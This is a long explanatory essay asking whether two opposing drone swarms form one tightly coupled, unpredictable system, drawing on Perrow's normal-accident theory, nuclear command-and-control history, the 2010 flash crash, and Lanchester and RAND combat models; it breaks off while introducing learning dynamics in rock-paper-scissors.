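# Swarm-versus-swarm engagements and whether two opposing drone swarms form one tightly coupled system

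## What a swarm-versus-swarm engagement is and what tight coupling means

Some analysts of autonomous weapons have concluded that two drone swarms fighting each other become one system whose outcome neither side's designers can predict. They reason that each swarm reacts to the other faster than a person can follow, so the fight takes a course that nobody on either side programmed.

A swarm-versus-swarm engagement is a contest between two swarms in which each can respond to the other's behaviour. Most known examples are computer simulations, but live ones go back to at least February 2017. Defense Daily reported that two research teams, each with ten unarmed gliders, held a mock dogfight in California that month.

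### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another by software and that an operator commands as a group, not one by one. Coordination matters much more than numbers. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers anything from three drones to thousands, provided that they carry out a mission together with little need for human attention. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) requires the drones to communicate with one another, so a hundred drones that attack at once without coordinating among themselves are at most a "proto-swarm".

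Much of what newspapers call a swarm falls short of this. Drones in light shows follow preset flight paths. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes current technology as one operator running many platforms. It finds that groups of drones that react collectively to new situations have not appeared at any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

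To coordinate, each drone reports its position to its neighbours or to a central computer, and software uses those reports to divide up the work. If every drone knows where the others are and follows the rule "the nearest one takes the target", they can divide the targets without further messages. When positions alone don't settle the matter, the vehicles can hold an auction, as a memo from MIT on decentralised vehicles describes. In a typical version, each vehicle bids a figure for how well placed it is to do a task, and the best bid takes the task. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple related method in one of its simulations. The program ranks targets by how far they have fled, assigns the closest pursuer to the farthest one, and then works down the list.

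Verbruggen distinguishes four ways to coordinate a swarm: a single leader that commands every drone, a hierarchy with several layers, a consensus reached by votes or by bids, as in an auction, and "emergent coordination", in which each drone just reacts to the drones around it. The leaderless arrangements have no single point of failure and need less bandwidth, but their behaviour is harder to plan.

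Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, divides tasks among drones in combat. The Decoder describes a typical mission in which a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. The software determines which of the two attacks and when, and if one drone drops out, another takes over its task. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, operations usually involve three drones, other units have launched up to eight, and tests had reached 25. At one stage the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network.

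### What the operator still decides

In the Swarmer case, a person selects the target area and authorises the attack before the drones work out the details.

Verbruggen describes four ways an operator can intervene later. The operator can switch the swarm to another packaged tactic from what the US Naval Postgraduate School calls a playbook. He can change a parameter, such as the minimum distance between drones. He can take remote control of one drone and let the others react to it. Or he can alter what the drones perceive, for instance by adding a virtual beacon or a simulated predator. Verbruggen expects the playbook to be the usual method on the battlefield.

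Several of these levers work indirectly. The operator changes what individual drones do, and the group's behaviour changes only after the drones have coordinated and moved to new positions. Badly timed orders can do harm. For example, several orders to close up can further scatter a swarm that has already partly scattered. Specialists use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that an operator sometimes does best to leave the swarm alone. So a working radio link and full authority do not guarantee that a person can usefully interrupt. Separately, the number of drones one operator can control has risen quickly. RUSI cites a 2007 study that put the limit at five vehicles even with perfect autonomy, and says 100 is possible today.

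Part of the difficulty is emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that results from many local interactions and is not written into any single drone's rules. Flocking birds are the standard example. Verbruggen points out that engineers can verify that each drone meets its specification without having verified the swarm. She also says that emergent behaviour is hard to predict or control, and that this is more of a problem when one emergent swarm meets another. She cites researchers who think that operators might struggle even to abort the mission of a swarm that acts dangerously. Emergent behaviour can still be predictable, however. Nobody could work out the shape of a flock from a description of one bird, but anyone who has watched a few flocks has a fair idea of what the next one will look like. Clark and colleagues run large numbers of simulated battles to find simple formulas for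 results that nobody could have guessed from the rules.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The phrase "tightly coupled" comes from the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems along two dimensions, and a system can be high on one and low on the other.

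Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Its signs include feedback loops, controls that serve several purposes, and information that reaches the operator only indirectly, according to Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. His civilian example is a university, where departments, courses and committees affect each other in unplanned ways. This rarely ends in disaster, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a mistaken decision.

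Tight coupling means that a system has little slack and leaves little time to intervene, so a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others. In such a system, processing cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Perrow's example is a dam. When part of a dam fails, everyone understands what is happening, but that may not help them isolate the failed part before it brings down the rest.

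Three Mile Island had both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and the staff would have easily handled any one of them alone. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow calls this a normal accident, one that arises from the combination of the two properties rather than from a single failed part. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, not that such accidents happen often.

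Perrow used the term "normal accident" sparingly. He argued that Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger did not qualify, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. A surprising or disastrous result is therefore not enough to show that an accident was normal in his sense. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety engineering, calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about people's ability to deal with the systems it describes.

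Two fighting swarms fit Perrow's scheme only in part. They plainly contain feedback loops, and their operators see them indirectly. Whether they have slack is less clear. Perrow regards spares that designers built in on purpose as compatible with tight coupling, so a spare drone that replaces a lost one does not necessarily count as slack. In his loosely coupled systems, substitutes that nobody planned for also turn up. More fundamentally, Perrow wrote about systems that people design, build and run, with safeguards against failure. Two swarms in combat have two sets of designers with opposing goals, nobody runs the whole, and each side tries to cause failures in the other. Perrow's vocabulary may still be useful, but applying it to a battle extends his theory to a case it was not built on.

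### Dynamical coupling

Mathematicians use "coupled" for something much weaker. Let *x* stand for the positions and velocities of all the drones in one swarm, and *y* for those of the other. If the change in *x* depends only on *x*, and the change in *y* only on *y*, the swarms are two systems that happen to share some airspace. They are dynamically coupled if each rate of change contains the other side's state:

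d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *y*)

Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, puts the same idea in terms of parameters. Some of the quantities that would otherwise be fixed for each system are, or depend on, changing quantities of the other.

Clark and colleagues simulate a battle in which each attacker has a constant thrust of strength 1 towards its target, a ship or base. Attackers between 2 and 3 units apart pull each other closer, and those less than 2 units apart push each other away, which holds the group together without collisions. Two further rules couple the two swarms. Any defender within 6 units pushes an attacker away, and at a distance of 2 units this push has a strength of 1, equal to the attacker's thrust towards its target. The defenders fly towards the average position of all surviving attackers. When one attacker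 swerves, that average shifts slightly, so every defender changes course, and this changes the push on every attacker nearby.

Losses are part of the same feedback loop. *Modeling and Control of Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements* (2021) notes that removing a drone changes how its own swarm moves and potentially how that swarm interacts with the other one, because the missing drone no longer attracts, repels or threatens other drones.

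In this mathematical sense, it is almost trivially true that two swarms that respond to each other form one system. Beer explains in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* that the behaviour of coupled parts is a trajectory of the whole system they form and cannot be attributed to any one part. He was writing about a simulated agent and its environment, but the point holds for any coupled pair.

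Tight coupling does not in itself make a system unpredictable. Wheeler's own example is James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and open the valve again. The governor and engine are thoroughly coupled, and this coupling is meant to hold the engine at a steady speed while its load and boiler pressure vary, so here feedback makes the outcome easier to predict.

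Two systems can be dynamically coupled without being tightly coupled. Chess players are dynamically coupled because each move depends on the position the opponent has left, but they have time to think, and somebody can stop the game. Postal chess and chess with one minute per player have the same rules and the same mutual dependence, and differ only in the time allowed. Two swarms that exchange manoeuvres within seconds may leave a person no time to think, but whether they do depends on their timing, which has to be measured.

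### Four tests for the evidence

The claim that two swarms become one unpredictable system combines several separate questions, and a given flight, simulation or battle may provide evidence on only some of them.

1. **Response:** does each swarm respond to the other?
2. **Speed:** is the exchange too fast for people to interrupt?
3. **Prediction:** can anyone predict the average outcome, and can anyone predict a single run?
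4. **Unknown opponent:** can a designer predict either one without knowing the opponent's software?

For two opposing swarms to form one tightly coupled system, each must at a minimum respond to the other, and much research leaves this out. *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation* (2022) notes that earlier methods for large engagements got their results by ignoring cases in which the enemy swarm adapts. When only one side reacts, the problem is closer to shooting at a moving target, and the results are of little use for predicting what two reacting swarms would do.

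An exchange is too fast for a person to interrupt if the situation changes materially before they can notice that something is going wrong, understand it, choose an order and send it, and the swarm can carry it out. The number of manoeuvres per second alone is not enough to determine this. The type of interruption also matters. A person may be able to call off an attack while the swarms are still minutes apart, even if nobody can control the last ten seconds of the engagement.

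Predicting an average is a different task from predicting a single run. Clark and colleagues simulate battles in which random draws at every step decide which drones are destroyed, so they report an attacker's chance of survival averaged over many runs. If that average is 50 per cent, about half the attackers may survive every battle, or all of them may survive in half the battles and none in the rest. In the second case the average is reliable but doesn't match the outcome of any single battle. A commander who fights once needs to know which case applies. The random draws also make a failure to predict one run weak evidence of interactive complexity, since a coin toss is unpredictable too and has almost no interacting parts.

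Simulations tend to make swarm engagements look more predictable than they would be in war, because the same people usually write both swarms. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) lists the attacker's unknown tactics as a separate challenge for swarm defence. But not knowing the opponent's tactics makes chess hard to predict too. A swarm engagement would pose a new problem if it stayed unpredictable even to someone who had both programs and could run them against each other a thousand times. If those runs ended in much the same way, the designers' only difficulty would be not having the enemy's code, and getting it would solve the problem. If the results varied widely, a designer with the code could estimate the odds but still couldn't predict the next battle.

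## The argument that two opposing swarms become one system

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, set out the argument with an imagined crisis. Two countries on the brink of war have deployed swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software scans for signs of an attack and has a split second to dodge or shoot back, or the swarm may be destroyed. One swarm's software then mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. That swarm reacts, the other responds, and the two countries may be at war before anyone has worked out what happened.

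Altmann is a physicist and Sauer teaches international relations. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article calls for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each side's software reacts to what the other side's drones do.
2. The reactions come faster than people can follow or interrupt.
3. Nobody has run the two programs against each other.
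4. Therefore nobody knows how the two will behave together until they meet.

They support the premise about speed with an argument about competition. They think people can stay involved only where a radio delay of a few seconds and a few minutes of thought would not lose them the battle or the drones. A side that avoids both delays has an edge, so each side has a reason to hand more decisions to software. They quote Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but that it might face a competitor more willing to do so. Competition is a good reason to expect fast exchanges, but it doesn't show how fast they would be.

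Competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, Paul Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), so nobody will have run the two swarms' programs together before they fight. Scharre is a Washington defence analyst who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He says that operators control an autonomous system by predicting what it will do and correcting it when they are wrong. The damage from a failure depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. An opposing swarm makes both prediction and correction harder, because the operator's own swarm is responding to a program he has never seen, and the fight has changed by the time he notices a problem. This can happen even if the software doesn't learn or adapt. In *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with The Cipher Brief, Scharre says that complex systems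 can be unpredictable even if they only follow rules.

### Untested and unpredictable

If nobody has tried the two programs together, nobody knows for certain what they will do. Altmann and Sauer draw a stronger conclusion, that the interaction of fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable. That requires another premise, that small differences in either program, or in the first few seconds, make a large difference to the result. Without that premise, an untested interaction may still be predictable. If an office has a heater set to 24 degrees and an air conditioner from another manufacturer set to 18, anyone can guess that both will run all day, even if nobody has tested them together. Altmann and Sauer add that it is technically impossible to foresee every possible outcome of an encounter between swarms. That is probably true, but people can estimate how likely different results are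 without foreseeing every possibility, as bookmakers do for football matches.

One of their own examples shows that an untested interaction can still be predictable. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Suppose one seller always charges 1 per cent less than the other, who always charges 25 per cent more than the first. Each round of updates multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book costs about $420 after ten rounds and over $2 million after fifty. Neither seller could have known this from his own program, but anyone who had both could easily have calculated it. The real price took weeks to climb, which left plenty of time to step in, and eventually one of the sellers did. The two programs reacted to each other and nobody had tested them together,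 but the case involved neither interactive complexity nor tight coupling in Perrow's sense.

Enemies also have reasons to be unpredictable on purpose. If an opponent can predict what an autonomous weapon will do, he can exploit it, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes the related point that a commander would presumably not want his own weapons to act too predictably. So some of the uncertainty in a swarm battle would be deliberate, and it would remain even if the swarms took turns and had an hour for each move.

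Altmann and Sauer had no swarm battles to learn from, so a reader might suspect them of treating speculation as evidence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, addresses the same concern about its own forecasts. It acknowledges that there is little historical data on how such weapons affect crises, but argues that defence planners have long relied on evidence-based prediction and have to think about how adversaries will respond. That seems a fair reason to do the analysis, but it supports claims about what two swarms could do, while Altmann and Sauer often write about what the swarms would do.

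### Two nuclear arsenals as one system

The idea that two enemies can form a single system is older than drone swarms. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay adapted from his 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, the Yale political scientist Bracken wrote that American and Soviet strategic forces had in certain respects combined into "a single gigantic nuclear system". Each side had sensors that watched the other's forces and warning systems. If one side raised its alert level, the other detected this almost at once and took precautions, which the first side could then read as a threat. Bracken feared that in a crisis the two sides could keep raising each other's alert levels until both governments thought their only choice was whether to strike first or second.

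Each side's own forces were tightly coupled too. In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed in the American warning system, which then falsely showed a missile attack from Soviet submarines. Crews readied about a hundred B-52 bombers, and the airborne command post for the Pacific took off from Hawaii.

Bracken's main example of the two sides reacting to each other is from April 1978, when two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The US raised the alert at several bomber bases and later moved the aircraft to other airfields. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. Here the feedback calmed the situation, as Watt's governor steadies a steam engine. Bracken thought peacetime checks made this possible and had also helped American commands deal safely with some 1,500 false alarms between 1979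 and 1982. But he argued that at a high level of alert, many of those checks would be gone and several alarming events might arrive together.

Bracken took his example of a disaster from 1914, when the European powers had mobilisation plans that set each other off. He stresses that there were no accidents in the usual sense that summer and that everything worked as intended. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books describes how Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, to put pressure on Austria without giving Germany an excuse to join in. The general in charge of mobilisation was horrified, because a partial call-up would have wrecked the plan for a full one, and the Tsar eventually ordered full mobilisation. Russia had days to think but no usable alternative, and having only one way to proceed is a sign of tight coupling even when events move slowly. If 1914 is a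 guide, two swarms could start a war that nobody wanted even if both worked as designed.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines mishaps within nuclear forces. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), which cites Sagan, lists several from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The US fired an unarmed test missile from Vandenberg in California while crews were converting the other missiles there to nuclear duty. A U-2 sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars its pilot was navigating by. Soviet fighters took off after it, and the US sent fighters armed only with nuclear weapons to escort it home. Moscow could have mistaken the flight for reconnaissance before an attack.

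Sagan also compared two schools of thought about such risks, in a table that UNIDIR reprints. According to high reliability theory, good organisation can prevent accidents and backups make a system safer. Perrow disputed this, arguing that backups often cause accidents by adding parts that can interact. None of the incidents from 1962 started a war, which could be due to good safeguards or to luck.

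Nuclear forces are in one respect a poor model for drone swarms, for a reason Bracken gives. Conventional armies, he writes, survived through loose coupling, because they could sacrifice part of the force to save the whole. With nuclear weapons, one submarine could destroy much of the enemy's bomber force, so commanders have to respond to even a small threat. Drone swarms seem more like conventional armies. Altmann and Sauer expect many of them to consist of cheap, disposable drones, so losing fifty would matter little. Commanders should therefore feel less pressure to use them before the enemy destroys them.

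The nuclear comparison fits better if the swarms can reach more valuable targets. Altmann and Sauer note that swarms could attack nuclear launchers, command systems and antennas, and they think this possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. A skirmish between two swarms near a missile base could therefore be a grave warning sign, even if the same skirmish over empty sea would be a minor loss.

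### The 2010 flash crash

Altmann and Sauer, like Scharre, use the stock market to show what can happen when rival programs interact. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that an automated program had taken 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and that its interaction with high-frequency trading programs had caused the rapid fall.

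Researchers and other government bodies have since disputed this account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and an official at another regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to the crash. The standard example of an unplanned interaction may therefore have been partly an attack. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, and that unanticipated interactions between rival programs may have been one of them.

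The analogy with stock trading fails when somebody needs to stop the process. Exchanges have shared rules and an outside regulator, and automatic "circuit breakers" suspend trading when prices fall too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre notes that nobody has the authority to impose such a halt in war, as do Altmann and Sauer, and all three consider swarms more dangerous than trading programs for this reason. Scharre concludes that militaries will have to build in their own safeguards, but a swarm that pauses while its opponent keeps fighting is an easy target.

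Other differences between markets and battles are more reassuring. A falling price reaches every trader at once, whereas a drone mostly affects the drones near it. Drones also run out of battery and ammunition, and they stop reacting once destroyed. In Scharre's worst case for a single runaway weapon, it keeps attacking the wrong targets, which could be terrible for anyone nearby, but it stops when its magazine is empty.

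### War as an interaction between opponents

An obvious objection is that opposing armies have always reacted to each other, and no general has ever been able to rehearse a battle with the enemy's staff. The usual reply is that, until now, people decided how each side responded, and they could hesitate before acting.

Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, gives an example from the Cuban crisis. American warships were dropping practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, the B-59, surface. Its crew had not been able to reach their commanders for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried nuclear torpedoes. Its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, judged that this was not a real attack and refused the consent the others needed to fire. Altmann and Sauer make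 a similar point about nuclear false alarms, which people could double-check because a missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours.

The strength of this reply depends on whether people use the time they have. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile. The electronic system that should have identified it as friendly failed, the operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot, and the Tornado's crew died. A little over a week later, a Patriot shot down an American F-18. Scharre treats both cases as normal accidents. Human supervision did not prevent the first mistake, but he credits the operators with regaining control quickly and thinks that a Patriot with nobody to halt it could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

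*Machine Failing* (2024) argues for a narrower use of the term "normal accident". In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without restarting. Specialists knew this and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. *Machine Failing* accepts that the system was complex and tightly coupled, but argues that this wasn't a normal accident, because people already understood the cause and had a fix.

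By that standard the Tornado case is doubtful too. Scharre quotes a Pentagon panel that had seen the identification system perform poorly in many training exercises. He answers that any single failure looks preventable afterwards, but nobody can anticipate all of them. Either way, the shootings of 2003 came from one side's equipment and crews, with no enemy software involved. The closest thing to an exchange happened the day after the Tornado was lost, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Those two systems reacted to each other, but both were American and one had a pilot.

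### Where the system ends

A more basic objection concerns the boundary of the system, because Perrow's theory did not cover enemies. Scharre raises this himself, writing that nobody is out to sabotage a nuclear power plant, whereas military systems exist because of adversaries. He concludes that an enemy adds to the risk of a normal accident by supplying false data, looking for weaknesses, hiding information and forcing the pace. UNIDIR takes a similar view. It expects autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, and its examples of possible causes of failure include inadvertent interactions, or "flash war", as well as hacking and jamming.

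This explains how an enemy can make one side's system fail, but causing that failure doesn't make the enemy part of the system.

Bracken's better reason for treating both sides as one system is that each side's warning sensors pick up the other side's alerts. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) still takes this approach for a world with nine nuclear powers, analysing their national command systems together with the "system dynamics" of their interlinked behaviour.

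In a crisis, rivals may also share a purpose, because often neither wants a war. If their swarms misread each other and start one, both governments have failed, much as a meltdown is a failure for everyone at the plant. Once serious fighting is under way, most of that common purpose is gone, and one side's failure is usually the other's success. Perrow's theory therefore fits two swarms monitoring each other across a border much better than two already at war.

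### Who wins, what they hit and how far it spreads

UNIDIR uses the word "accident" only for failures in which an autonomous weapon harms people nobody meant to harm, or does so at a time or place nobody intended. Under this definition, losing to better tactics once the fighting has begun is not an accident, though it may greatly surprise the commander. It is an accident if his swarm attacks his own troops or an airliner, even if he wins.

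An "unpredictable outcome" can mean uncertainty about who wins, what the swarms attack, or how far the fighting spreads. Scharre worries most about weapons that attack the wrong things, especially their own side. Altmann and Sauer worry that a crisis could escalate into war, or a limited war into a larger one. Neither report's argument depends on the winner being unpredictable.

An engagement can have a predictable military result but unpredictable political consequences, or the reverse. Two swarms over a strait might destroy each other at a predictable rate, and the first shot might still start a war. In another engagement, the winner might be hard to predict, but the effects might stay confined to the two forces because both swarms attack only drones inside a small area. A simulation that counts surviving drones can therefore help predict who wins, but it can't show a war spreading unless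 it also includes governments, as some wargames do.

The last step of the escalation argument is less automatic than the others because a government usually has to decide what to do after the first shots, even when both sides have autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer accept that swarms won't lead to escalation under all conditions, and that their mechanism doesn't apply if only one side has autonomous weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), which Leys quotes, Scharre warns that a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could still fire when people wished it hadn't, and that de-escalation might be difficult if it had killed someone. Leys argues that with the right rules autonomous weapons may help prevent unintended escalation. If the swarms have destroyed only each other's drones, nobody has died, and the two governments may have hours or days to decide whether to treat the incident as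 an act of war.

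## What mathematics says about predicting two interacting forces

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of two forces that destroy each other. Each side's losses depend on the other's numbers at every moment, so the two forces are fully coupled, yet basic arithmetic is enough to work out the result before the fight starts.

### Lanchester's square law

Suppose *R* red drones fight *G* green ones, and every drone can shoot at any enemy. In one unit of time each red drone destroys *r* green drones on average, and each green drone destroys *g* red ones. In the notation of MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, the two sides lose drones at these rates:

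d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves d*G*/d*R* = *rR*/*gG*, or *rR* d*R* = *gG* d*G*. Integrating both sides gives

*rR*² − *gG*² = constant

This quantity stays the same throughout the fight, so its starting value determines who wins. If it is positive, green runs out of drones first. If the drones are also equally good, red has √(*R*² − *G*²) left, where *R* and *G* are the starting numbers. With 25 red drones against 20 green ones, √(625 − 400) = 15 red drones survive. With 25 against 24, √(625 − 576) = 7 survive.

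Red's lead grows during the fight, from 5 drones to 15 in the first case and from 1 to 7 in the second, because a shrinking side does less and less damage. This feedback magnifies a small advantage, but the result is still exactly predictable. If both sides shoot ten times as fast, the first battle takes a tenth of the time and still leaves Red with 15 drones, although a person has much less time to stop it.

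Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argues that wars are unpredictable partly because they are interactions between two living forces. He calls a system nonlinear if its interactions are an irreducible part of it, and such systems can produce effects out of proportion to their causes. This may describe wars well, but interaction alone is not enough to make effects disproportionate. In Lanchester's model, the two forces interact continuously, yet doubling both forces only doubles the number of survivors. For example, 50 drones against 40 leaves 30, and 100 against 80 leaves 60.

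*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that simulations of particular historical battles have matched the records poorly, and attributes this to chance. The right equation depends on how the two sides fight. If equally good drones pair off in duels, both sides lose them at the same rate, and a swarm of 25 that destroys a swarm of 20 has only 5 left. The forces in Lanchester's equations don't manoeuvre, unlike the simulated swarms for which Clark and colleagues sought simple formulas.

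### Adding chance

*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) models two forces that lose one unit at a time. The probability that a side suffers the next loss is proportional to the enemy's current strength. If 25 drones face 20, the smaller side has a 25/45, or 56 per cent, chance of losing the next drone.

For *M* equally good drones against *N*, the chance that the side with *M* wins is approximately Φ(θ), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below

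θ = ½(*M*² − *N*²) / √((*M*³ + *N*³)/3)

With 25 drones against 20, this gives the larger side about a 90 per cent chance of winning. With 25 against 24, it gives only about 60 per cent, and the fight becomes even if the larger side loses the first drone.

When 25 drones fight 24, the winner also typically has more survivors than Lanchester's answer of 7. Kearney and Martin's formulas leave the side with 25 about 12 drones on average if it wins, and the side with 24 about 11 if it wins. If the odds are lopsided, however, they find that most single battles end close to Lanchester's figure.

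In this model, outcomes are more predictable when the swarms are larger. The larger side almost always wins at 250 against 200, but not at 25 against 20, although the ratio is the same. At 250 against 240, its chance of winning is about 78 per cent, so the winner remains uncertain near parity even with hundreds of drones. The gain in predictability depends on losses being independent. Drones in a swarm usually share software and radio links, and if one fault or jammer disables fifty at once, large numbers give much less protection against bad luck.

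### Threshold rules and the RAND study

In Lanchester's model, forces fight to the last unit and make no decisions. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) let the forces make a few decisions but included no randomness. They found that adding troops to one side could turn its victory into a defeat, a result modellers call non-monotonic.

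*Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* (Vinyard, 2001), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the rules in full. A small, efficient Blue force fights a larger Red one. Each side has five blocks of 300 troops in reserve, and a block arrives 70 time steps after that side calls for it.

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Loses at each step | Red's current numbers ÷ 2,048 | Blue's current numbers ÷ 512 |
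| Calls reinforcements | when Red has at least 4 times Blue's numbers, or Blue falls below 80% of its starting strength | when Red has at most 2.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red falls below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraws | when Red has at least 10 times Blue's numbers, or Blue falls below 70% of its starting strength | when Red has at most 1.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red falls below 70% of its starting strength |

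For many starting strengths the results are sensible. If Blue starts with 900 troops, Red wins only if it starts with about 2,800 or more. But if Blue starts with 450, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's starting strength increases from 700 to 1,800.

A smaller battle shows how this can happen. Blue starts with 150 troops and Red with 500. Blue drops below 120 at step 128 and calls for help. At step 195 it drops below 105 and withdraws, three steps before the reinforcements are due, so Red wins. If Red starts with 600 troops instead, it outnumbers Blue four to one, so Blue calls for help immediately and 300 reinforcements arrive at step 70. Red then has 581 troops against Blue's 430 or so. That is less than 1.5 times Blue's numbers, so Red withdraws and loses, with all 1,500 of its reserves unused.

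Here speed does affect the winner, because Blue's reinforcements take 70 steps to arrive however fast the fighting goes. If both sides killed three times as fast in the second battle, Blue would withdraw after about 53 steps, before its reinforcements arrived, and Red would win.

A single jump of this kind doesn't make a system chaotic. A chaotic system follows exact rules, but tiny differences in its starting state keep growing until they change its whole course. Vinyard illustrates this with the rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* by 4*x*(1 − *x*). Two runs that start near 0.7 and differ only in about the sixteenth decimal place are unrelated after 40 or 50 steps, because the gap roughly doubles at each step.

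Lanchester's own model can't produce chaos, because only the two force sizes change in it. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) cites a theorem from the early 1900s that rules out chaos when only two quantities change in continuous time. The RAND model also has delays and sudden arrivals of reinforcements. Each arrival changes the force ratio that triggers the next call for reinforcements, so a small difference in timing can affect the rest of the battle. Dewar and colleagues traced the reversals to chaos caused by these reinforcement decisions. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) found that a defender's withdrawal rule in another model could also lead to chaos, or to steady or oscillating behaviour.

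RAND was concerned with defence planning. According to the journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), many modellers claim only to show which of two weapons or force structures is better, not to predict battles. If more strength can produce a worse result, even that comparison is unreliable. A swarm designer who compares two versions of the software in a few simulated battles has the same problem.

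Critics answered in *Phalanx*, a bulletin for military analysts, and Vinyard summarises the dispute. Louer, who had met similar trouble in a US Army model in 1971, recommended varying the inputs and drawing the decision thresholds at random. Dewar, Gillogly and a colleague produced an example in which random thresholds made the reversals worse. Cooper objected that other limits in their example stopped the random thresholds from having any effect. He also showed that the reversals disappeared if the decision to withdraw took account of reserves as well as troops in combat. Huber and Tolk largely removed the reversals with rules tied to each side's mission. Julian Palmore pointed to the computer's rounding errors, which can grow like any other small difference.

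Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, concluded that where a modeller adds randomness, and how much, matters a great deal. Vinyard's results agree. He varied the RAND model's settings in pairs, and 78 of his 144 maps of the results contained reversals. Making the kill rates random reduced the reversals about ten-thousandfold on average by his measures, but some other combinations of random settings increased them about a hundredfold. When randomness smooths out the reversals, each side has a region where it reliably wins, and in the band between them the model gives only the odds of winning.

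Swarm software is likely to contain many rules like those in the RAND model, such as retreating when outnumbered or sending a reserve when losses pass a limit. The model is therefore good evidence that two simple sets of rules can produce results that surprise the people who wrote both. It is weaker evidence that swarms in general are unpredictable, since its results were orderly over large ranges and a different withdrawal rule removed the reversals. A swarm designer may not be able to remove them that way, however, because he can change only his own side's rules, while Cooper could change both.

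### Opponents that learn from each other

In all these models the rules stay fixed. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, looked at what happens when both sides keep adjusting to each other. Two players repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors, and each gradually plays a move more often if it does better than his average against the opponent's current mix of moves. If *x*ᵢ is how often the first player uses move *i*, it changes at the rate

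d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (payoff of move *i* − the player's average payoff)

Both payoffs depend on what the second player is doing, and he is adjusting by the same rule.

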